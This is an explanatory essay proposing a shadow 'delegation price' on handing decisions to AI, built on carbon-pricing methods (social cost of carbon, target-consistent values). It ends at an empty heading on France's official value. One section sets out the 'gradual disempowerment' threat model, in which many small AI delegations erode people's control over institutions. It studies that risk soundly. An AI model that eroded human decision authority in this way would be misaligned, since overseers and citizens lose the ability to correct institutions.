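# Damage-based and target-consistent carbon values as models for pricing the loss of human control

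## Shadow prices and the gradual loss of human control

A shadow price is a value that decision-makers assign to something that has no market price, or whose market price leaves out part of its cost. Governments apply shadow prices to travel time, small changes in the risk of death, and greenhouse gases. For example, a civil servant comparing two hospital designs multiplies the carbon dioxide emissions from each by a set number of pounds per tonne and adds the result to that design's costs, even though the hospital will never pay this amount.

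A similar price might apply to delegation, meaning letting an AI system make a decision that a person or human institution would otherwise make. Some researchers expect that many such acts, each sensible on its own, will together produce control loss, a decline in people's collective ability to steer and correct the institutions they depend on. A delegation price would be a charge or decision weight attached to an act of delegation for its share in that decline. No government appears to use one, and the price of carbon is the obvious model for constructing one.

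### One delegated decision

Newham, a borough in east London, has around 7,000 residents in temporary accommodation, the highest figure in England. Jessel's *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations* describes how the council places them. Staff use spreadsheets to list the 20 households that best fit each property, based on bedrooms, medical needs, children's special educational needs and the rent top-up a household can afford. Each list takes a caseworker about three hours, and the property has often gone by the time staff have contacted all 20 households.

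The council has developed a prototype called Domus that produces the list in under three seconds, with a percentage match beside each household. Nathan Nagaiah, the council's head of AI, said it was 89.2% accurate in trials, compared with below 60% for the spreadsheet method. Nagaiah is in charge of the project, and neither figure comes with a definition of an accurate match, but the time saved is reason enough to want the tool.

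On this description, Domus takes little authority from anyone. Officers review every match, and the full council would have to approve a wider roll-out. But human decision authority is the power to make a decision and have it take effect, which is more than formally approving it. Suppose the tool works well for five years. Busy officers might stop building lists by hand, new recruits might never learn how, and the council might cut the posts that the three-hour task used to justify. An officer would still approve each list, but if the ranking started to disadvantage a kind of family that the data describe badly, fewer staff would notice, and even fewer could do the job without the tool. Nagaiah expects a better outcome, in which officers spend the saved hours talking to residents about why they are becoming homeless.

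Even on the gloomier assumption, the loss in one borough is small. Residents can still complain, vote or go to court, and humans still hear them. Any serious concern has to rest on the number of delegated decisions, because the housing list could become one of many millions in councils, banks, hospitals and employers. *AI in local government* (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found that AI was most often used for tasks such as note-taking, which hand over hardly any authority, though it also found increasingly sophisticated uses.

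A single service can include both administrative work and decisions. *Cutting admin, not corners* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), a post from the UK housing ministry, describes officers who assess eligibility and make formal decisions about the council's duties, but spend much of their time on repetitive administration. An AI system that types up an interview and one that decides whether the council owes a family a home both save officers time, but only the second involves delegating a decision.

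### One tonne of carbon

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, defines an externality as an impact of a market transaction on parties other than the buyer and seller. Pollution is its standard example. Over some months, a driver burns enough petrol to release a tonne of carbon dioxide. The driver pays the filling station for the petrol, but the warming affects everybody, including people not yet born. The harm to other people is the external cost. The driver's own share of the harm is far too small to change the driver's plans.

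Economists have begun to model AI in the same way. In the benchmark model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), each AI agent is too small to influence a risk that all the agents share. A large controller that directs many agents has a reason to account for the risk they add, because the loss would hit all its clients. A council with one ranking tool is like one of the small agents.

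A shadow price puts the missing cost back into the calculation. Suppose a council is choosing between two heating systems for a school (the numbers are invented). The first system costs £10,000 less but emits 100 tonnes more over its life. At a shadow price of £50 a tonne, the extra emissions count as £5,000, so the first system is still cheaper overall. At £150 a tonne, they count as £15,000, and the second system is cheaper. The two systems cost the same at £100 a tonne, which appraisers call the switching value.

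The price applies to a marginal change, meaning one more unit with everything else held constant. One tonne makes no detectable difference to the climate, so the council can use the same price for the first and the hundredth tonne from its heating system. This reasoning holds only for small changes. The previous edition of the UK government's *Green Book* (2022) described cost-benefit analysis as "marginal analysis" that compares options against a static model of the world. If a change was large enough to alter the relationships in that model, officials had to study it separately, before the cost-benefit analysis.

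Marginal cost also differs from average cost. Suppose total damage is D = cS², where S is the amount of gas in tonnes and c is a constant. The average damage per tonne is then cS, but one more tonne adds about 2cS, so a price based on the average would be half as high as it should be. Similarly, a delegation's "share" in control loss is the extra loss it causes given all the delegations already in place, which could be very different from an equal share of the total.

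Carbon also shows the difference between a flow and a stock. Emissions are a flow, which scientists measure in tonnes per year. The carbon dioxide in the air is a stock:

stock next year = stock this year + emissions − natural removals

Warming depends on the stock of greenhouse gas in the air. Cutting emissions reduces the flow, but the stock keeps rising as long as more gas enters the air than oceans and plants take out. The harm from one tonne therefore continues for as long as it adds to the stock, and a price that counted only the year of release would miss most of that harm.

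Delegation may have a stock too, though its contents are less clear. The flow is the decisions that people hand over this year, and the stock might be lost skill, eliminated jobs and procedures that only a machine can run. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models one version. In this model, people have a stock of unaided ability to reason and check, which shrinks without practice. They also accumulate a "debt" of AI-assisted work that they could not have reproduced or verified. This debt compounds and goes unnoticed until the AI fails.

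Meng derives from this a tax on AI use that rises with the ratio of debt to ability. The tax is similar to a delegation price, but it covers a narrower loss, because an official can keep every skill and still have no power to enforce a decision. The model is also theoretical, and Meng leaves open whether the effect is large in practice.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why millions of useful delegations could add up to something worse than millions of small inconveniences. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want. This is partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people very far without damaging themselves.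 This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending equals around 70% of output. Workers spend their wages, and firms make what people will buy. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictatorship needs guards who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work that credits states' need for people with pushing governments to educate their populations and extend political rights.

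AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits loses less when its citizens are badly educated or refuse to cooperate. An automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. The Newham caseworker is a minor example, since officials who apply laws and rules can see when a case does not fit them.

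The best historical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country whose government relies largely on revenue such as oil money and less on taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to be more independent of their populations. The parallel is only partial, because oil states still need human soldiers and administrators. It supports the claim that dependence on citizens matters, but it cannot show what happens when nearly all of that dependence disappears.

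People can lose control without anyone choosing that outcome. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to a rival that does not. A ministry may hand decisions to AI to lower its costs, and a state may do so because it fears falling behind its neighbours. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process inside institutions, which treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, remove it, and become less able to exercise it with each round. People keep their votes and formal authority but lose actual power.

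The obvious remedies can also shift the problem. If governments replace lost wages with payments funded by AI profits, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. This distinction is useful for pricing because a delegation that a council can reverse next year should add less to the stock than one it cannot reverse.

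The argument implies that delegation reduces human control, but not by how much. Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they do not estimate the loss of control from one more delegation. Whether delegation does this harm at all is in dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technical progress as their common assumption, while *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real AI use, does not treat deference to AI as a problem in itself. If the argument is right, though, better decisions by each council or firm would not help, because each already decides well by its own accounts, which leave out the loss of control.

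### What a delegation price would do

The price would enter the decision as one more cost. Call R the retention cost, meaning what an organisation gives up by keeping a decision with people. Call q the amount of human decision authority that the delegation would hand over, and p the delegation price per unit of authority. The organisation delegates when

R > p × q

In Newham, three hours of a caseworker's time at an assumed £30 an hour makes R about £90 per list. If p × q comes to £20, the council uses the tool, but if it comes to £120, the council keeps the task with its staff or looks for a version that hands over less control, perhaps one in which officers still build every tenth list themselves. For a note-taking tool, q is close to zero, so the price has little effect on the decision. Only the three hours is a real figure in this example, and q has no accepted unit.

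A public body would include the shadow price in its appraisals. The UK government's list of social costs and benefits for officials to consider includes labour, crime, greenhouse gases and fraud, but not human control over decisions. A firm has no general duty to count the costs it imposes on others, so it would need either to be charged the price or to have a reason to adopt it voluntarily.

An AI system could also use the price. For example, an agent that manages a council's housing repairs might be able to either pick a contractor itself or refer the choice to an officer. If its instructions included a delegation price, it would refer the choice whenever there was little to gain from choosing by itself. This third use could become the most important, because an agent working through a long task may make hundreds of decisions that no person consciously delegated to it.

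Unlike a tax, a decision weight of this kind moves no money. The UK government leaves taxes out when it values a proposal because they only transfer money between the state and everyone else. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. They doubt that taxation suits some rights-based harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and a citizen's loss of say over public institutions may well be another such harm. Many AI taxes would also fail to target the loss of human control. A tax on AI revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would treat a note-taking tool and a tool that decides cases alike if they earned the same.

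A ban forbids every delegation in a class, however valuable. That may be right for a few grave decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals. But a ban does not affect the millions of small delegations outside that class. A price applies to those too, and it discourages the least valuable delegations while letting the most valuable go ahead. However, it does not guarantee any particular total amount of delegation unless someone sets it with a total in mind.

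Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, treats the two approaches as alternatives within one theory. Perrier argues that the standard proof that competitive markets are efficient still works in an economy with AI delegates, once their effects on autonomy are "priced, assigned, governed, or held fixed". The theorem does not specify which of these to choose or provide a numerical value.

Carbon pricing offers two models for setting a price on delegation. The social cost of carbon is the discounted value of all future damage from one more tonne of emissions. The target-consistent carbon value is the price per tonne at which emitters cut enough to meet a fixed target. The UK government now bases its carbon values on the cost of meeting its targets. A delegation price could start from an estimate of the harm people suffer from losing control, but that would require putting a money value on something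 nobody has yet measured. It could instead start from an authority floor, a fixed minimum of human decision authority that total delegation may not breach, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

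## Carbon prices derived from estimated damage

Economists have spent more than thirty years trying to put a money value on climate damage, most of which lies in the future. Their main result is the social cost of carbon, which adds up the discounted damage from one more tonne year by year:

SCC = MD₁/(1 + r) + MD₂/(1 + r)² + MD₃/(1 + r)³ + …

MD₁ is the tonne's marginal damage one year from now, MD₂ its marginal damage in the year after, and so on. These figures are net of any benefits from warming. The discount rate, r, determines how much less a loss counts for each year it is delayed. At 2% a year, $1 of damage a century from now counts as about 14 cents today, and at 7%, about a tenth of a cent.

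### From one tonne to a price

Nobody can observe the damage from a single tonne of carbon dioxide, so economists calculate it with an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple model of the climate to a model of the world economy. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first presented in 1990. US agencies used to average the results of DICE and two similar models, PAGE and FUND. In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced all three with newer components but kept the same basic procedure.

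The modellers begin with a baseline projection of population, income and emissions, which EPA extends to 2300. A climate model converts the emissions into warming. A damage function, an equation that converts the size of a change such as warming into a loss of value, gives the loss in each year. The modellers repeat the calculation with some extra emissions in one year. The difference in each year's loss, divided by the number of extra tonnes, is the marginal damage for that year. They then discount these amounts and add them up.

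EPA used three damage functions. One adds up losses by sector within small regions, another does so country by country, and the third summarises earlier studies. EPA ran the calculation 10,000 times for each function, drawing random values for the uncertain inputs, and averaged the results. At a 2% discount rate, a tonne emitted in 2020 came to $190. The price rises to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and $310 for one in 2050, because an extra tonne does more harm when the world is already hotter and people will be richer and willing to pay more to avoid harm.

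### A worked example

A much simpler version fits on one page. Suppose the world economy produces $110 trillion a year and never grows. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, immediately and permanently. The damage function is the one in the 2016 version of DICE, which Pezzey (2018), in *High unknowability of climate damage valuation*, gives as

share of output lost = 0.00236 × T²

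where T is warming in degrees. At 2°C, the world loses 0.94% of its output, or about $1.04 trillion a year.

The price depends on the slope of this curve, meaning how much the loss grows with a little more warming. The slope is 2 × 0.00236 × T, which at 2°C is 0.94% of output, or $1.04 trillion, per degree. (The percentage matches the total loss only because we chose 2°C.) One tonne adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree, so it costs the world about 47 cents a year. A loss that recurs every year forever is worth the annual amount divided by the discount rate. At a 2% rate, the loss from one tonne is worth $0.47 ÷ 0.02, or about $23.

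If damage rises with the cube of warming instead of the square, and the constant is chosen to keep total damage at 2°C the same, the function becomes 0.00118 × T³. Its slope is 3 × 0.00118 × T².

| Warming | Output lost, squared | Price, squared | Output lost, cubed | Price, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | $23 | 0.9% | $35 |
| 3°C | 2.1% | $35 | 3.2% | $79 |

The carbon price depends on the slope of the damage curve, so knowing exactly what 2°C of warming would cost the world each year is not enough to calculate it. If a quadratic and a cubic curve give the same damage at 2°C, the cubic curve gives a price at 3°C that is more than double the quadratic one.

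All these prices are low partly because the imaginary economy never grows. If output grew by 1% a year and nothing else changed, yearly damage would grow with it, and the $23 price would rise to about $47.

### Why published estimates differ

Pezzey moved the DICE carbon price from $29 to $5,929 by changing a few inputs. Changing the damage function alone could increase it to $156. The replacement function, from the economists Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, adds a term with warming raised to the power of 6.754. DICE's original function and the replacement give similar losses at 1.5°C of warming, about 0.5% and 0.7% of output, but at 4°C they give about 4% and 50%. Because the functions differ so little at low warming, evidence from today's climate can hardly show which is right.

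The standard DICE damage function puts the loss from 4.1°C of warming at only 4% of output, so the model's "optimal" policy lets the world warm by that much before temperatures peak in 2165. Pezzey reports that climate scientists usually react to such projections with disbelief or dismay.

The discount rate matters about as much as the damage function. Many economists build it from the Ramsey formula:

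r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is economic growth, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus used 1.5% for ρ and 1.45 for η, while Stern used 0.1% and 1. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is about 3.7% with Nordhaus's values and 1.6% with Stern's. In DICE, Stern's values raise the carbon price from $29 to $263.

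Stern chose a very low ρ for ethical reasons, because it gives people born in 2100 nearly the same weight as people alive now. Nordhaus and EPA instead base their rates on market interest rates. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defended EPA's cut in the central rate from 3% to 2%, arguing that market rates had fallen since the government calculated the 3% figure in 2003. Resources for the Future is a research institute that helped build EPA's methods, so it was partly defending its own work. But surveys of economists also give a median of 2%, and very long housing contracts in Britain and Singapore imply about 2.6% for payments a century away. Even a small difference in the rate has a large effect on the price. EPA's price for 2020 is $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

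A third source of disagreement is which harms a model covers, since any harm it leaves out counts as zero. EPA's estimates leave out most damage from changes in rainfall and extreme weather, as well as ocean acidification and the effects of conflict and migration across borders. They also leave out most tipping points, thresholds beyond which a little more warming causes a large and often irreversible change. Dietz and colleagues estimated in 2021 that including eight tipping points would raise the average price by about 25%. EPA concluded that its figures were probably too low.

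Models can also produce similar totals from very different estimates of each kind of damage. For a tonne emitted in 2030, EPA's regional damage function gives $233 and its country-level function gives $219, but farming accounts for $4 of the regional figure and $103 of the country-level one. The regional function offsets this with much higher health damage and $47 of lost labour productivity, which the country-level function omits. The two totals therefore support each other less than they appear to.

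Finally, the price depends on what everybody else emits. In the worked example, the same tonne costs more at 3°C of warming than at 2°C. A government that expects strong climate policy should therefore use a lower price than one that expects none. This is a problem if the price is supposed to help decide how strong the policy should be.

National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) criticizes EPA for estimating a 2050 carbon price of $310, up from $85 in the government's earlier estimates, while assuming less than a third of the future emissions. Lower emissions should have reduced the price, so EPA's other changes must have more than offset that effect. The lower discount rate and new damage functions could do so without any inconsistency. The article's stronger objection is that EPA never showed how much each change contributed.

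### The newest estimates

In research published in 2026, Frances Moore and colleagues estimated that the output workers lose to heat stress adds $41 a tonne to the carbon price, with a 90% confidence interval of $1 to $108 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*). They combined climate projections with data on people's exposure to heat at work and a model of the whole economy. They also updated their farming estimate, which fell from $95 to $29. Together, the two changes lowered the price of a tonne emitted in 2025 from $204 to $179.

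In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, final version 2026), Bilal and Känzig estimated a carbon price above $1,200. Most earlier studies compared each country's economic growth in its hot and cool years. Bilal and Känzig instead examined how world output responds when the whole planet is unusually warm. They found that 1°C of warming cuts world output by more than 20%. They attribute this to storms, extreme rainfall and other hazards that track global temperature but that a single country's temperature does not capture.

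The choice between global and local temperature accounts for most of the gap. Energy Monitor reported that an early draft of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* put the price above $1,000, but that the same calculation with local temperatures gave $151. Trembath and Brown, in *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, objected that the draft's figure of $1,056 was outside the range of existing estimates. That is a reason for caution but does not identify a mistake. A more specific worry is that the method has few observations, because the planet has only one average temperature each year. The estimate also changed between drafts, with another giving a 12% loss per degree and a price of $1,367.

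Damage estimates also depend on how warming is distributed within the year. Projections often add the same number of degrees to every day. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, lets the seasons warm at different rates and applies a relationship between daily temperature and growth from 1,659 regions. The estimated damage to annual growth in the middle of the century is about 16% larger than with uniform warming.

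### Fat tails and guesswork

Averaging over thousands of model runs works only if the average approaches a fixed value as runs are added. In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for climate change it might not. Expected damage is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each worse catastrophe does ten times the damage of the one before and is a hundred times less likely. Each catastrophe then adds a tenth as much to the total as the one before, and the sum stays finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit.

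A probability distribution has a fat tail, roughly, when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide leave us with such a tail. He also assumed, as is standard in economics, that a further loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay almost any amount for a little more protection against the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend an infinite carbon price, but the lesson was that the price may depend mainly on where the modeller cuts off the tail, and ordinary data provide little guidance on where to do so.

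Nordhaus replied that the result requires both a fat enough tail and an unlimited value on avoiding ruin. People accept small risks of death for modest rewards, so they do not behave as if they placed an unlimited value on their own survival. Any upper bound on that value makes the price finite again, but someone still has to choose the bound.

Government modellers have dealt with the tail in more practical ways. From 2010, US agencies also published a higher price, taken from the 95th percentile of the model results. EPA's 2023 method gives more weight to damage in futures where people are poorer, and its results have a long tail of high values. However, random draws cannot produce a catastrophe that the models leave out. EPA also acknowledged that it had probably undervalued risk, because η has to represent both how people compare present with future consumption and how much they dislike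 risk. EPA's values for η are between 1.0 and 1.4, while some research on risk suggests 2 to 10.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argues more broadly that modellers have neither a theory nor data to predict what high warming would do to the economy, so they pick a convenient equation and the model makes their guess look precise. Making the inputs random does not help, because nobody knows the right probabilities either. Pezzey quotes Pindyck's suggestion that the economic impact of warming may be "unknowable". Frank Ackerman and colleagues, who built an alternative version of DICE, admitted they had chosen their range of damage exponents to be comparable with other analysts' guesses.

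Many modellers reply that damage estimates rely less and less on guesswork. Newer damage functions draw on statistical studies of how weather has affected deaths, harvests and work, and one such study estimated that 6°C of warming would cost the United States 4–9% of its output. Pezzey doubts that these methods can predict the effects of so much warming. Between 1950 and 2010, the global average temperature never changed by more than about 0.3°C from one year to the next. Local temperatures vary much more, but the effects of a hot summer are a poor guide to those of a century of warming, during which people may adapt or whole regions may become unliveable. The modellers' reply is convincing for modest warming but much weaker for 4°C or more, where the damage functions differ most.

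The range of estimates has not narrowed. *Carbon values literature review* (Evans, Knoedler-Thoma and colleagues, 2021) found that it may even have widened. The review advised the UK government, which had given up damage-based values in 2009, not to return to them.

Pindyck does not conclude that the price should be zero. He would ask experts how likely various large losses are and feed their answers into a simple model. This would make the guesswork visible, though the experts would have no better data on a world at 4°C than the modellers.

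### Values in the United States

US agencies began to price carbon regularly after a court ruling in 2008. The Department of Transportation had set a fuel economy standard without giving any value to lower emissions, and a federal appeals court sent the rule back. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". A working group of federal agencies began publishing common values in 2010, which later administrations changed repeatedly.

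| Year | Main price per tonne | Discount rate | Damage included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | $1–7 | 3–7% | United States |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 (EPA) | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Since 2025 | None | None | None |

*EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) gives the three sets of figures. The first Trump administration's $1–7 values came from the same models and the same climate and damage data as the $51 value, but the administration counted only harm within the United States and used higher discount rates. These two choices, about whose losses to count and how much weight to give the future, cut the price by at least 86%.

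The United States has a practical reason to count damage worldwide, apart from concern for foreigners. Americans benefit when other countries cut emissions, and those countries may cut more if the United States counts the harm its emissions cause them. In 2023, Canada adopted values identical to EPA's.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates, and EPA later announced that it was revisiting the Biden administration's figure. In a May memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told federal agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires. The memorandum told agencies that must quantify emissions not to assign them a dollar value, on the grounds that uncertain figures would mislead the public. Its reasons include doubts about economic growth, discount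 rates and future technology, which many modellers share, but also doubt about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all.

Some of this resembles Pindyck's criticism, but the result is very different. When an agency adds up costs and benefits in dollars, a harm without a dollar value adds nothing to the total, so the instruction has the same effect as setting the price at zero. Uncertainty alone cannot justify a price of zero, because the true cost could also be far above $190.

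The choice of carbon price could have a large effect. On 14 September 2026, EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. EPA's fact sheet estimates that the final rule will save up to $310 billion. At $190 a tonne, and ignoring differences in timing, about 1.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions would cancel out that saving. At $51, it would take about 6 billion tonnes, and at a price of zero, no amount of extra emissions would cancel it out.

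Federal policy does not bind states' own planning. Pope reported in October, in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026), that the Virginia governor's new energy plan included the social cost of carbon. Some members of Congress question whether the method follows federal guidance, while others worry that the estimates are out of date and too low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

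## Carbon prices derived from a fixed target

A government can price carbon without estimating damage if it has already decided how much the country may emit. Officials list the ways of cutting emissions, rank them from cheapest to most expensive per tonne, and work up the list until the cuts meet the limit. The target-consistent carbon value is the cost per tonne of the last cut they need.

### Four ways to cut emissions

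Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes a year and its government sets a limit of 70. The country must cut 30 tonnes and has four options, whose costs are invented for this example.

| Option | Largest possible cut | Cost per tonne | Cut at a limit of 70 | Cut at a limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | 10 | £20 | 10 | 10 |
| New boilers | 10 | £50 | 10 | 10 |
| Electric vans | 15 | £90 | 10 | 15 |
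| Cleaner cement | 10 | £200 | 0 | 5 |

At a limit of 70, the cheapest plan uses all the cuts available from insulation and boilers, plus 10 tonnes from vans. The last tonne cut costs £90, so the carbon price is £90. The average cost is about £53 a tonne because most of the cuts come from cheaper options.

If the government lowers the limit to 60, the country uses up the cuts available from vans and needs to cut 5 tonnes from cement. The price jumps to £200, and the total cost of the plan rises from £1,600 to £3,050.

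Cheaper technology has the opposite effect. If the cost of the van option falls from £90 to £40, vans move ahead of boilers in the ranking. At a limit of 70, the country now takes 10 tonnes from insulation, 15 from vans and only 5 from boilers, so the carbon price is £50. The carbon price falls by £40, less than the £50 fall in the cost of vans, because boilers are now the last option needed.

None of these figures depends on the damage emissions cause. If scientists discovered that a tonne of emissions did twice as much harm as they had thought, the price would stay the same until the government changed the limit. A damage-based price would rise after such a discovery, but it would not respond to a change in the limit. Evans and colleagues point out that it would have rated British projects the same before and after the UK adopted its net zero target.

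A limit also has to be binding, meaning that it changes what people do. At a limit of 100 tonnes or more, nobody needs to cut anything, so the price is zero. No price can achieve a limit of 50 tonnes, because the four options together can cut only 45.

### The price as a Lagrange multiplier

The same price comes out of a standard method for finding the cheapest plan under a constraint. Call the four cuts a, b, c and d, and the limit L. The government wants to minimise the total cost, 20a + 50b + 90c + 200d, while making at least 100 − L tonnes of cuts. Lagrange's method adds any shortfall to the cost, with a weight of λ per tonne:

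20a + 50b + 90c + 200d + λ × (100 − L − a − b − c − d)

Each tonne cut from vans changes this sum by 90 − λ. If λ were below 90, van cuts would make the sum larger, so the plan would include none of them and emissions would exceed the limit of 70. If λ were between 90 and 200, the plan would include all 15 tonnes and cut more than needed. Only when λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is 90 can the plan include only some of the van cuts and meet the limit exactly.

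It is also the saving from relaxing the limit by one unit. With a limit of 71, the country could skip one tonne of van cuts, and its costs would fall from £1,600 to £1,510. If C(L) is the lowest cost of meeting limit L, then

λ = −dC/dL

A few limits are consistent with a range of carbon prices. With a limit of exactly 80, allowing one more tonne saves £50 and allowing one tonne less costs £90, so any price between the two is consistent with the limit. Real economies have thousands of ways to cut emissions, with small differences in cost between them, so the range is usually narrow.

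The idea of setting a limit first and then a price dates from the late 1960s. According to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of the idea, in 1968 Allen Kneese and Blair Bower suggested doing this with uniform pollution taxes, and John Dales suggested tradable permits. Baumol and Oates (1971) formally proved the tax version in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*. Economists had long recommended taxing pollution at the value of the damage it does, but Baumol and Oates observed that hardly anybody could measure that damage. They proposed that the authorities choose a standard, such as a level of oxygen in a river, admit that it is somewhat arbitrary, and tax discharges at a uniform rate. If the river is still too dirty, the authorities raise the tax.

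Baumol and Oates proved that a uniform tax meets the standard at the lowest cost. Every firm cuts its pollution until a further cut would cost more than the tax, so all firms end up with the same marginal cost, and shifting cuts from one firm to another cannot save money. The required tax rate equals the Lagrange multiplier, which Baumol and Oates called the "shadow price of the pollution constraint". The proof assumes that firms minimise the cost of whatever they produce and are too small to influence the tax or the prices of what they buy, but it does not require them to maximise profits.

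The savings can be large. In the four-option example, requiring every option to deliver two-thirds of its potential would also cut 30 tonnes, but would cost £2,700 instead of £1,600. Baumol and Oates cited a comparison by Kneese and Bower in which uniform charges would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls.

### Finding out what cuts cost

A marginal abatement cost curve charts the options for cutting emissions in order of cost, with tonnes along the bottom and cost per tonne up the side. Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one further tonne after the cheaper cuts have been made. In a talk that Getlink (2026) summarised, the French economist Christian Gollier gave heat pumps as an example of a cheap way to avoid a tonne, and a 110 km/h motorway speed limit as a very expensive one.

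Evans and colleagues describe two ways of drawing the curve. In one, experts estimate the cost and potential of each technology separately and rank them, as in the table above. This is easy to follow, but it treats the options as independent. In reality, an electric van saves more carbon if the power stations are clean, and this year's installations may make next year's cheaper. Expert curves also tend to leave out the reasons people fail to make cuts that would save them money, such as inertia or poor information.

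Alternatively, analysts can run a model of the energy system or the whole economy many times, tightening the emissions limit each time, and record the cost of cutting the last tonne. This method accounts for links between sectors. The last tonne cut can seldom be traced to one technology, because the model adjusts several at once. The models still represent innovation and behaviour poorly, and many treat farming and forestry only roughly.

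Both methods use costs that vary widely from place to place. A commission of economists found in 2017 that the carbon price needed to make wind replace coal was eight times higher in Germany than in the United States. Even so, most of the model estimates the commission reviewed for keeping warming to 2°C put the 2050 price between $100 and $250 a tonne in 2005 dollars. Evans and colleagues conclude that target-consistent values generally vary less than damage-based ones. But the range of prices leaves out disagreement about how much warming to accept, because someone had to decide that before the modelling began.

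### How the price changes over time

So far the limit has applied to a single year. A carbon budget limits total emissions over a longer period, so the government also has to decide when to make the cuts.

Suppose the discount rate is 3%, the last tonne cut this year costs £100, and the last tonne cut next year will cost £110. The country could cut one more tonne now and one fewer next year. Total emissions would be the same, but it would spend £100 to avoid a cost worth £110 ÷ 1.03, or about £107, today. It should keep moving cuts forward until next year's price is only £103. On the cheapest path, then, the price grows at the discount rate:

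price in year t = starting price × (1 + r)ᵗ

This is the Hotelling rule, which Harold Hotelling derived in 1931 for mines and other exhaustible resources. A mine owner faces the same choice of whether to sell a tonne of ore now or later. According to *Why wait?* (2026), the rule determines how fast the price of such a resource grows, while its level depends on the size of the stock. A smaller carbon budget raises the price in every year by the same proportion.

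A higher discount rate lowers a damage-based price. Under a carbon budget, it lowers the price in early years but raises it in later ones, while total emissions stay the same.

Published prices often break the rule. *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle* (Gollier, 2024) reports that many models produce carbon prices that grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, well above normal interest rates. The UK government's 2019 values rose by 15% a year for a decade, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network. If the future is certain, such steep growth means a country is leaving too many emissions cuts until later.

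The future is uncertain, however, and there are several reasons to depart from the rule. Some favour a price that starts higher and grows more slowly. When early use of a technology makes it cheaper, cutting emissions today also lowers the cost of later cuts. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) derives a general formula in which this learning keeps the price's growth rate below the interest rate. The growth rate is also lower if the government cares about damage along the way as well as total emissions, because warming that arrives sooner does harm for longer. A cautious government may also want to make extra cuts early in case the target tightens or clean technology improves less than expected.

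Other reasons favour a lower starting price and faster growth. A government that expects a cheap replacement for fossil fuels can wait for it. Gollier also shows that a rigid budget makes future carbon prices very uncertain, because the price must adjust to every surprise about costs. Investors in clean technology bear that risk, and Gollier argues that the expected price should grow fast enough to compensate them.

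Slow-changing capital also makes the ranking of options by cost unreliable. In *When Starting with the Most Expensive Option Makes Sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2018) found that it can be better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne through public transport than $15 to avoid one in another sector. Writing for VoxEU, they explained that cutting emissions takes time and requires long-lived investments, so the most expensive and difficult sectors need to start first, even if technology never improves. In the four-option example, suppose the limit will fall from 70 to 60 in ten years and rebuilding the cement plant takes ten years. The rebuilding has to start now, although a government guided by a £90 carbon price would leave cement alone.

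### France's official value

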